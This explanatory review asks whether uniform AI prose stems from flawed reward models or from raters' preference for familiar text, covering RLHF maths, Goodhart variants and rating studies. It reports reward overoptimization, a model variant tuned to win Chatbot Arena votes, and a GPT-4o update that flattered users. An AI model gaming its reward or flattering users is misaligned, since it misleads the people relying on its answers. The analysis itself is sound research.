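# Is uniform AI prose a flaw in the reward or the average taste of raters?

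## What is homogenized prose, and how does training on ratings work?

Homogenized prose is writing that is alike in wording, form or ideas across a language model's answers to one request, across different requests, or across models from different companies. In a small experiment that has become the standard example, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025, *Artificial Hivemind*) asked 25 language models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at settings that allow plenty of randomness. On a plot that puts similar answers close together, the 1,250 answers formed two visible groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver.

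Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found a somewhat different pattern. They gave the request to 15 newer models and used another language model to label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers and a weaver in 13.6%, fewer than a sculptor or a pickpocket. (The shares overlap because some answers gave several metaphors.) In 2,150 answers that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models, the shares were 90.2% for the river and 3.3% for weaving. Both sets therefore have one dominant answer and a long tail of rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance, so using it as the example favors the claim of uniformity.

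Developers train chat models partly on ratings. People compare answers, and training makes the kind of answer they choose more likely. One explanation for why models often compare time to a river is that the score used in place of those ratings during training is a flawed measure of good writing, and training has optimized for it too strongly. The other is that training has correctly learned what the average rater rewards, and the average rater is happy with the river metaphor. The metaphor is consistent with both explanations. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, so models that rely on it may have collapsed into repeating it or may be matching a human habit.

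### Phrases, forms and ideas

Repeated phrases are the easiest to count. *Antislop* (2025) divides the frequency of a word or phrase in a model's fiction by its frequency in human text. For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the ratio is 85,513 for the name "Elara" and 1,192 for the string "heart hammered ribs". These ratios are so large partly because people rarely write either one, so plain rates are a useful check. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports "testament to" 222 times per million words in model text and 7 times in a comparable human corpus, and the phrase is common in text from several companies' models.

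*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) measures the probability that two characters drawn at random from a set of stories share a name, which requires no human corpus. If there are N characters in total and c of them have a given name, the probability is the sum of c(c − 1) over all names, divided by N(N − 1). The average across 20 models was 7.3%. Giving the models a list of overused names to avoid shifted the concentration to new names, which suggests that the repetition comes from how models choose names and has little to do with any particular name, such as "Elara".

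Texts can repeat the same grammatical patterns even when almost all the words differ. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) replaced each word with its part of speech and searched for sequences, called templates, that recur across a collection. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template. Templates six words long appeared in 95% of model-written summaries of film reviews, compared with 38% of the human texts. The gap was much smaller for summaries of medical evidence (88% compared with 83%), because human writing in that genre is also formulaic.

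Those models are old now, but newer counts show a similar pattern. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) reports 7.13 tricolons (groups of three parallel items) per model document and 3.73 per document by human experts. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compares essays on public debates. On one set of topics, models go straight from a supporting passage to a proposal in 29.4% of cases, compared with 12.3% for human writers. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) cites a count by Druck and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra uses corrective phrasing such as "not just" at roughly 12 times the human rate.

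Outputs can repeat an idea without sharing words or grammar, and counting those repetitions takes a reader or a substitute for one. *Echoes in AI* (2025) describes a prompt for which 16 of 100 outputs mention a bakery as a landmark. Searching for the word "bakery" would catch that repetition but would miss a recurring plot turn that is worded differently each time.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared whole stories written by people and by ten models in response to the same 44 prompts from a Reddit forum for amateur fiction. An automatic judge, which agreed with human annotators on 82% of a test sample, saw one story as a reference and picked which of two others was more similar to it. When one of the two came from the same source as the reference, the judge picked it 80–90% of the time for most of the larger models, but 30.8% of the time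 for human stories. Chance would be 50%, so a person's story was usually closer to a model's story than to another person's. The models seem to write near the middle of the human range, with people's stories scattered around it.

### Similarity scores and their limits

The loss of variety shows only across many outputs, as the essay *Generative AI mode collapse* notes, so somebody who asks once can't see it. Researchers therefore sample many answers and compare them in two ways, which *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) labels intra-model (repeated samples from one model) and inter-model (samples from models that different teams trained independently).

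Researchers usually measure how similar texts are with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate network assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Jiang and colleagues drew 100 open-ended queries from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 answers per query from each model. For 79% of model-query pairs, the average similarity among the 50 answers exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by companies in different countries, used some of the same whole phrases in their blurbs for iPhone cases.

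Answers from different providers' models have become more similar over time, though how much depends on the task. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, pairing only models from different providers. On a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects, the average distance between answers (1 minus the similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang's queries, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

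Whether 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different queries, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues object that any answers that stay on topic will score higher than that. They looked instead at pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the original comparison implied.

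An embedding score can rank two sets of answers to the same prompts by how similar the answers within each set are, but it can't distinguish a shared idea from a shared topic, length and tone. We also lack the most useful number, which is how similar people's answers to these queries would be. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out, but set it aside because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

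Rewriting experiments avoid this problem because each rewrite can be compared with its human original. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026), Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro polish 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts, all written before ChatGPT's release. The meaning hardly changed. The variance of a writing-complexity score, which measures how much the texts differ in style, fell by 21–50% where the change was statistically significant, but it rose slightly when Llama 3 corrected the grammar of abstracts.

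The models Sourati tested are several generations old. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) repeated the exercise on 300 personal stories with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tracked 13 markers of style. All three models shifted each marker in the same direction. For example, they used longer words and fewer first-person pronouns and function words. Asking them to preserve the author's voice made the shifts about a third smaller but did not change their direction.

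### From a rater's choice to a trained model

Training begins with a base model, which developers have trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. It continues text but does not reliably answer requests, so developers first fine-tune it on example requests paired with good answers (supervised fine-tuning). The result usually serves as the reference model for later training.

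Then come the ratings. The model writes two or more answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Raters disagree, and each choice carries little information, so the next step turns many choices into scores. The standard way is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Every answer gets a score r, and the chance that a rater chooses answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

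P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If 60% of raters choose a river metaphor over a weaver metaphor, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes nothing, because the formula uses only the gaps between scores.

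Raters cannot judge every answer a model might write, so developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry formula. Its scores are then used in place of the raters' judgments, including on text that no rater has seen.

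In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. With no brake, this would drive the model toward whatever odd text happens to score best. The brake is a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference model. A number β sets its strength, and training tries to maximize

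average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model)

The best possible solution has an exact form. For an answer y to a prompt x,

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Combining the two terms of the objective under one logarithm gives the constant β ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and π\*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so π\* is the optimum. Actual training gets somewhere near that optimum.

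Suppose the reference model writes the river four times as often as the weaver, and the river's reward is higher by the same 0.41 as before. The formula raises the odds of the river over the weaver from 4:1 to 6:1 with β = 1, and to about 230:1 with β = 0.1.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above to express each answer's reward in terms of the trained model's own probabilities, then substitutes that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. The unknown Z(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so developers can train the language model directly on the recorded choices. Developers often have another language model make these choices instead of people because it is cheap and fast, though Jiang and colleagues found that AI judges and reward models are less well calibrated where human raters disagree.

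With either method, prose can become uniform for several reasons. Raters may favor familiar text when other qualities are equal, a tendency that researchers call typicality bias. The reward model may predict their preferences wrongly, and a small β may exaggerate a slight preference. The reference model may also be narrow before any training on ratings, and there is direct evidence for this. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, measured the similarity of answers from two families of open models after each stage of training. Most queries already had an average similarity above 0.7 after supervised fine-tuning, and DPO and the reinforcement learning after it added only a little. A score of 0.7 means little by itself, given what different ideas score, but the comparison between stages is more informative because it uses the same queries.

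One objection, raised in *Generative AI mode collapse*, is that the examples for supervised fine-tuning often come from other companies' chat models, so a model can pick up the effects of preference training indirectly. A smaller experiment by Fortier and colleagues partly answers this objection. They fine-tuned a base model on about 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors on unrelated subjects, and the model still most often compared time to a river. After they added a single example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still wrote about rivers in 48% of its answers. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to change that.

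Blaming ratings for all uniform output has misled people before. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an early and detailed post, borrowed the term "mode collapse" from work on image-generating networks that get stuck on a few outputs. It applied the term to text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that gave nearly the same answer every time to questions like "are bugs real?". The post's original title attributed this behavior to reinforcement learning from human feedback. The author discussed it with dozens of people over several months before learning that OpenAI had apparently trained the model another way.

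## What would separate a flawed reward from a faithful one?

The river metaphor could come from a flawed reward or from one that correctly learned raters' taste. The two explanations make different predictions about what raters would choose if asked again about the trained model's prose. Testing these predictions requires exact definitions of "flawed" and "faithful".

### Goodhart's law in prose

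Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as the collapse, under optimization, of the statistical relationship between a proxy and the optimizer's intended goal. It describes four variants, which often occur together. In the examples below, the goal is good fiction and the proxy is usually a reward model's score.

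Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a story's score equals its true quality plus a random error, picking the highest-scoring of many stories selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. When quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a story that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) derive this result in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and conclude that, with errors of this kind, expected quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

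Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes text beyond the range where anybody checked the score. Among the stories that people rated, those with three similes a page may have been better than those with none. A reward model that learned to score similes highly may then give its best score to a page with a simile in every sentence, which no rater saw. Gao's team gives an example it had seen, in which trained models wrote very long answers where people would have wanted short ones.

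In causal Goodhart, a feature accompanies quality without producing it. Writers who know a city well tend to name its streets, so street names may be a good sign in human stories. A model that adds street names to raise its score doesn't gain the knowledge that made those stories good. Garrabrant's earlier post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, gives a way to recognize this variant. The problem goes away if you only select high-scoring texts from existing ones, and returns when you change texts to raise their scores.

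Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with its own goal. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks models by visitors' votes between two anonymous answers. In *Lecture 9* of his course on preference training, Nathan Lambert recounts how Meta announced its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 with a second-place ranking on the site. Meta got that ranking with a variant, tuned for the site's voters, that wrote long, relentlessly enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The model it released ranked far lower. The voters did prefer the variant's answers, but their votes didn't measure the model that people could use.

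### Raters, question and rule

A reward is a faithful aggregate if it ranks answers as the raters' judgments would when combined by a stated rule. To call a reward faithful in this sense, one must specify the raters, the question they were asked and the rule for combining their judgments. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask for the same three things in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, and also ask how people's expressed judgments relate to their actual preferences.

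The rule matters even when everybody's taste is known exactly. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 voters rank three options, which might as well be three openings for a story:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Under instant runoff, C drops out because it has the fewest first places. Four of its voters then move to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second place, so C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. The pairwise majorities form a cycle: A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method discards the narrowest of these majorities, so B wins. A reward that put any one of the three openings first could therefore be faithful to the same 23 people. Standard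 reward learning comes closest to the Borda count, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

The raters and the question they are asked need the same care. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarize Reddit posts. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that that project's researchers considered fairly poor. Stiennon's team therefore gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions and sent them regular feedback. On a subset of comparisons, the raters then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). A reward that fits those ratings is faithful to raters the researchers had taught what to look for. Untrained raters might have ranked the same summaries differently.

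### Where the path from taste to text can break

Several steps lie between what readers value and what a model writes. Each can fail while the others work:

- What readers value on reflection can differ from what they choose in a quick comparison. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, locate a fundamental fault here. They argue that raters favor familiar text, so prose could become uniform even with a perfect reward model and perfect optimization.
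- Individual tastes can differ from their combination. If half the raters choose a new style 90% of the time and the other half choose it 40% of the time, the pooled figure is 65%, which looks like mild general approval. Halpern and colleagues focus on this step. They object that a single reward treats disagreement between people as noise around a judgment they all share.
- The raters' choices can differ from the reward model's predictions. Stiennon's team had people make small edits to improve summaries. Where an edit also made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. Gao and colleagues locate overoptimization mainly at this step.
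- The reward can differ from the trained model's outputs, for example when a small β exaggerates a slight preference. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the training objective itself, whose best solution under common settings concentrates on few answers.

*Why AI writing is mid*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, attributes uniform AI prose to several steps in model development. Developers balance style against many other aims, for instance, and averaging over users suppresses quirks. Companies also often pay the people who create training data per item, which gives these workers a reason to move on quickly from rich or complex answers. The essay adds that better prose earns little money compared with better code.

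The fault may also arise at different training stages in different models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some model families lose most of their variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO, and that models sometimes end up more varied than the texts they should match. Some repetition comes from specific training data. Hamilton and Mimno, cited by Mozo Quesada and colleagues, traced one open model's habit of writing about "Elias" and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

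### When a bias counts as Goodhart

Writers use different names for a failure between reflection and choice, though they often agree about the facts. Zhang and colleagues write the reward implied by raters' choices as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is how well answer y really serves request x, and ε is noise. The middle term uses π_ref, the probability that a base model gives the answer, as a proxy for how typical the text is. The weight α is the strength of the raters' bias toward typical text.

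If α is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' choices perfectly will also learn their liking for typical text. Someone whose goal is r_true will call this Goodhart's law, because the raters' choices were already a proxy, while someone who wants to give raters what they choose will call it faithful learning. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition can't resolve this disagreement, because it refers to the goal the optimizer intends, and a developer could intend either.

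Gao and colleagues take the first view, counting the mismatch between people's labels and their actual intent as a second source of overoptimization, which their own experiments don't capture. Lambert similarly describes reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy". But he takes both views of length in his lecture. He calls it "Goodhart's favorite axis", but also notes that average users prefer longer answers and that developers train models to match the average labeler.

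For factual questions, researchers can partly separate usefulness from familiarity by comparing answers that raters marked as equally correct, as Zhang and colleagues do. Poems have no correctness rating. If raters pick the more familiar of two poems, somebody has to judge whether that is a bias or simply their taste, because the ratings alone don't show which it is. Naming the gap, such as "quick choices differ from considered ones", is therefore clearer than arguing about whether Goodhart's law applies.

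### The fresh-rater test

Researchers can test whether the reward model reflects raters' choices without first agreeing on what good writing is. They save copies of the language model at several points, from before preference training to well past where training would normally stop. Each copy answers prompts not used in training. New raters from the same pool then choose between the outputs of earlier and later copies, with the same instructions, pay and time per comparison as the original raters.

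The judgments have to be new because the reward model may have fitted noise in the original ones. They also have to come from the same pool of raters under the same conditions, because a difference in taste between two groups would otherwise look like an error in the reward.

Stiennon and colleagues ran an early version of this test on summaries. They trained models against one reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, then asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavy optimization made them worse, and eventually labelers preferred the summaries less as their reward scores rose. Gao's later experiments replaced people with a large "gold" reward model because human labels were too expensive. They therefore measure how well one model's scores track another's.

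As a hypothetical example, suppose a reward model scores pairs of fiction outputs, one from earlier in training and one from later. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, its scores predict that raters will choose the later output 80% of the time, which corresponds to an average score gap of about 1.39 if the gap is similar in every pair. If fresh raters also choose the later output 80% of the time, the reward is accurate on average over this stretch of training, for this pool of raters and the question they were asked. In that case, raters usually choose the later prose even if it has become more uniform.

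If fresh raters choose the later output 65% of the time, the gap in their preferences is about 0.62, less than half of what the reward model predicted. The extra training still gave raters more of what they choose. Regressional Goodhart alone could produce this result. It only partly supports the claim that the reward is flawed, because the reward exaggerated the size of the preference but got its direction right.

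A result of 45% is much stronger evidence against the reward, because raters now prefer the earlier output even though the later one scores higher. This is overoptimization, and it means the later prose can't be explained as what this pool prefers. Normally distributed noise can't cause the reversal by itself. More likely, the reward model overvalues some features outside the range it learned from, rewards features that never caused quality, or occasionally makes very large errors.

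*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, where optimizing the measure too far is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The paper proves that which one applies depends on how often extreme errors occur, known as the tail of the errors. The 45% result is the harmful kind. The useless kind would give a result near 50% between two late copies, while at 65% the training is still doing some good.

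The 80% in this example has to be a predicted probability, not the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the later output higher. Raters disagree, so even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice. Suppose it scores the later output higher in 80% of pairs, and raters have a 75% chance of picking the higher-scored output in every pair. They will then choose the later output in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of cases, even though the reward has no fault. Two such raters would agree with each other 62.5% of the time, which is realistic, since Stiennon and colleagues report 66.9% agreement between labelers on summaries of news articles.

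With 400 independent comparisons, the 95% margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so a result of 45% could still be a tie. With 1,000, the margin is about 3 points. Comparing only the first and last copies can also miss one in between that raters like more. Raters might choose the last copy in 65% of comparisons with the first and still prefer one from halfway through, which would mean training helped at first and then went too far.

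Even a clean result doesn't show why raters chose as they did. Later outputs differ from earlier ones in many ways, and raters may prefer their clearer structure and only tolerate the stock phrases. Finding out whether raters like the phrases requires pairs of texts that differ in little else. The test also doesn't measure variety. If 60% of raters choose a river metaphor over a weaver metaphor and the reward model predicts 60%, the reward passes, even if the trained model uses the river metaphor 99 times out of 100.

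Quick comparisons also cannot show that such comparisons are misleading. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that validated almost anything users said, and withdrew it three days later. According to Lambert, users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people, had preferred the update, while expert testers had reported that it "felt off". New users tested the same way would probably have preferred it too.

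To test whether raters' choices match their considered preferences, researchers have to keep the same raters and change the conditions, for example by giving them time to read both stories slowly and choose again. If they chose the later story 80% of the time at first, as the reward model predicted, but 45% of the time after a slow reading, the reward would be faithful to their quick choices but not to their considered ones.

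## Do raters prefer familiar prose?

People tend to like things that are familiar and things that are easy to take in. If this tendency affects raters' choices, a reward that fits those choices perfectly will favor familiar prose, and so will a model trained on it. This is the strongest argument that models have learned raters' real taste. The evidence comes from psychology experiments much older than language models and from a large set of ratings of chatbot answers.

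### Exposure and fluency

The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after seeing it repeatedly, even when no reward comes with it. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, Zajonc (1968) told 72 people that they were learning to pronounce foreign words and showed them invented "Turkish" words up to 25 times each. The participants then guessed how good or bad each word's meaning was. The words shown most often varied from person to person, so the sound of a word couldn't explain the result. All 12 words were rated better by people who had seen them at least five times than by those who had seen them at most twice. The effect also appeared for 11 of 12 characters resembling Chinese, which people only looked at, and for 9 of 12 photographs of men's faces.

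Liking rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 1 to 2 exposures raised it about as much as going from 10 to 20. Zajonc uses this to explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures make almost no difference to someone who has already seen a word a thousand times. Raters may therefore already prefer common phrases to unusual ones, but reading a common phrase a few more times in a rating session should add little to that preference.

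Repeated exposure can also reduce liking. Zajonc cites an experiment by Alpert in which listeners disliked unfamiliar rhythms at first, came to like them with repetition, and then grew indifferent. Taken together, later experiments with visual material show that liking rises over the early exposures, peaks, and then declines. A reader who sees the name "Elara" in every story may be past that peak, while a rater who sees one answer at a time may never reach it.

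In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) explain the exposure effect as one case of a broader effect of fluency, the ease with which a person processes something. They propose that greater fluency brings greater aesthetic pleasure. In one of their experiments, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by an outline flashed too briefly to notice. When the outline matched the picture, people recognized the object faster and liked the picture more. In another, people liked a picture of a lock more just after reading the word "key" than after reading an unrelated word.

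These experiments made a picture easier to process without changing the picture itself, so its merits can't explain why people liked it more. In a follow-up, experimenters told people that background music might be affecting their feelings, and related words no longer made them like the pictures more. People had apparently treated a pleasant feeling as information about the picture until they could attribute the feeling to the music. Readers who learn that a smooth phrase is a chatbot habit might likewise stop counting its smoothness in its favor.

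The experiments mostly used pictures, shapes and single words, so they don't measure taste in prose. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that their work deals with mild pleasures. They also separate beauty, which they define as pleasure that comes without reasoning, from aesthetic value, since a painting can please the eye and have no artistic merit. *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) points to a second body of research, which links aesthetic preferences to things that are difficult to process. There is still good reason to expect raters to lean toward familiar prose when other qualities are equal, but measuring how much they do requires ratings of text.

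### Typical answers in rating data

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) looked for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, then tested whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

They measured how typical an answer is by the average log-probability that a base model gives its tokens (words or pieces of words). Averaging keeps a long answer from looking unusual only because it has more tokens. In their formula for the reward, α is the weight on this average. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Both estimates are far from zero, and different companies built the two base models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely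 to explain the result.

If α is on the Bradley–Terry scale, as the formula assumes, it describes a modest preference. If one answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as another's, its reward is higher by 0.57 × ln 2, or about 0.40, and raters would choose it about 60% of the time.

### How a slight preference becomes uniform prose

Training can turn this modest preference into a much stronger one. The best solution to the training objective multiplies the reference model's probability by exp(r/β). Since exp(log π_ref) is just π_ref, putting Zhang and colleagues' formula for the reward into this factor gives

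exp(r(x, y)/β) = exp(r_true(x, y)/β) × π_ref(y | x)^(α/β) × exp(ε(x)/β)

The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears into the constant Z(x). Multiplying the rest by π_ref and collecting the powers leaves

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Among answers that are equally useful, the second factor is also constant, so only π_ref^γ determines their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which shifts probability toward answers that were already likely. Lowering a model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its choices are, has the same effect.

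With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. If the base model writes one of two equally good metaphors twice as often as the other, the trained model writes it 2^6.7, or about 100, times as often. If the base model divides its answers 50%, 30% and 20% among three metaphors, the trained model divides them about 97%, 3% and 0.2%. With β = 1, however, γ is only 1.57 and the 2:1 ratio becomes about 3:1, so the outcome depends on the KL penalty as much as on the raters.

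The 100:1 figure is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model. Zhang and colleagues fitted α to average log-probabilities per token, while the exponent γ applies to the probability of a whole answer. These measures are the same only for answers one token long. If one 100-token answer is twice as probable as another of the same length, their average per-token probabilities are almost equal, and a per-token α of 0.57 would raise the ratio only to about 2.1:1. If one answer's tokens are on average twice as probable as the other's, the same α multiplies the existing odds by about 52, whatever the length. The HelpSteer result is therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

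The derivation also uses the same model to measure typicality and to anchor the KL penalty. In practice, the anchor is usually the fine-tuned model, whose distribution may already be narrow. The typicality term acts on that distribution but still favors text that is likely under the base model.

Typicality acts as a tiebreaker here, so a rarer answer can still win if it is better. In the 2:1 example with β = 0.1, the two metaphors become equally common if raters who don't favor typical text would choose the rarer one about 61% of the time. The effect should be strongest for requests with many answers of similar quality, such as jokes and metaphors, and weakest where one answer is clearly best. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect.

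### Getting variety back by asking differently

If training has mainly sharpened the choice of a single answer, a different kind of request might recover some of the lost variety. Zhang and colleagues argue that each kind of request has its own most likely reply. The most likely reply to "tell me a joke about coffee" is one particular joke, but the most likely reply to a request for five jokes about coffee is a list, which is unlikely to repeat the same joke five times.

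In their method, Verbalized Sampling, they prompt a model for several answers and a probability for each. They can increase variety further by requiring every answer to have a probability below some threshold. When they used this method to ask Claude Sonnet 4 for US states, the probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often the states appear in a large training corpus. When they asked directly, it kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas.

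For creative writing, Zhang and colleagues scored variety as 1 minus the average embedding similarity, expressed as a percentage. The scores below are averages across the models they tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| A list of five | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

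By their measure, the method recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. Quality fell somewhat, as scored by another language model, but it fell less in larger models. A version of the method that had the model reason first avoided the drop in larger models.

Asking for a plain list produced 59–89% of the gain in these scores, so the probabilities may matter less than the number of answers. Human ratings of stories were more favorable to the probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories 2.74 on average for single requests, 2.76 for lists and 3.06 for Verbalized Sampling. For jokes, the list accounted for nearly all of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that Verbalized Sampling did worse than a plain request for all the answers on simple questions with many valid answers. When GPT-4o could give up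 to 100 answers, the plain request reached 92.8% coverage and the original Verbalized Sampling prompt reached 77.6%. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%.

Whichever prompt works best, these results are good evidence that trained models can still produce much of the variety they don't show by default. They are weaker evidence about why that variety was lost. Asking for five answers should also increase variety if supervised fine-tuning narrowed the model, or if the training objective concentrated its answers without any bias in the ratings. The case for typicality bias as the cause still depends mainly on the HelpSteer estimate.

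### Is a liking for typical text a bias?

Of two equally correct answers, one may be better organized, more idiomatic or closer to what the user asked for. Many of these merits also make text more predictable. A base model gives low probability to misspellings, broken formatting and sudden changes of subject, and raters have good reason to mark them down. Some of the estimated α may therefore reflect a preference for better writing, which the correctness rating doesn't measure. Matching pairs on clarity and coherence as well as correctness would show how much of the preference for predictable text remains.

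Matching answers on correctness ratings could also hide part of the bias. Reber and colleagues note that people rely on fluency when they judge whether a statement is true. If raters gave fluent answers too much credit for correctness, the less fluent answer in a pair with equal ratings may be the more correct one. The correctness ratings would then already include some of the raters' preference for typical text, and comparing helpfulness afterward would understate that preference. So 0.57 could be too high or too low as a measure of bias.

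Calling this preference a bias also assumes that readers don't value typicality for its own sake. If they do, α log π_ref is part of what makes an answer good, and training amplified a taste rather than a bias. The total reward, the trained model and its uniform prose are the same under either description.

For some kinds of writing, the second description is plausible. A familiar metaphor, such as a river, serves a reader who wants to understand an idea quickly better than one that needs explaining. Reber and colleagues also argue that ease of processing is a source of beauty, which would mean that a reader who enjoys a smooth sentence isn't making a mistake. In their priming experiments, people did credit a picture with ease that came from elsewhere, but the ease of a familiar sentence comes partly from the sentence itself, and the writer may have worked hard to make it easy to read.

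The objection is weaker for fiction and poetry, where many readers want some surprise. Under Reber and colleagues' distinction between beauty and aesthetic value, a rater can enjoy a familiar poem more and still think a stranger one is better. If raters are asked only which answer is better overall, we can't tell which judgment they made. HelpSteer can't settle this because its ratings measure how helpful a chatbot's answers were, and raters who like conventional explanations may not like conventional stories. Expert readers often prefer less familiar writing.

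### Do people prefer the overused words?

Stock words allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare texts with the same content but different vocabulary. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, such as "delves", that ChatGPT-3.5 uses more than people do and that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no other obvious reason. They had ChatGPT write pairs of abstracts, one with these words and one without, and asked 201 people in India which they preferred.

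Participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the overused words, but the difference could easily be chance. The clearest result was that they chose an abstract only about 42% of the time when "delve" appeared in its first sentence. For other abstracts with the overused words, the figure was about 52%, too close to 50% to mean much with 607 relevant ratings. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with AI, which would fit the finding that people discount a pleasant feeling once they can explain it. They also fault their own design, because making ChatGPT use "surpasses" in the summary of a study where the word doesn't apply produces a worse abstract.

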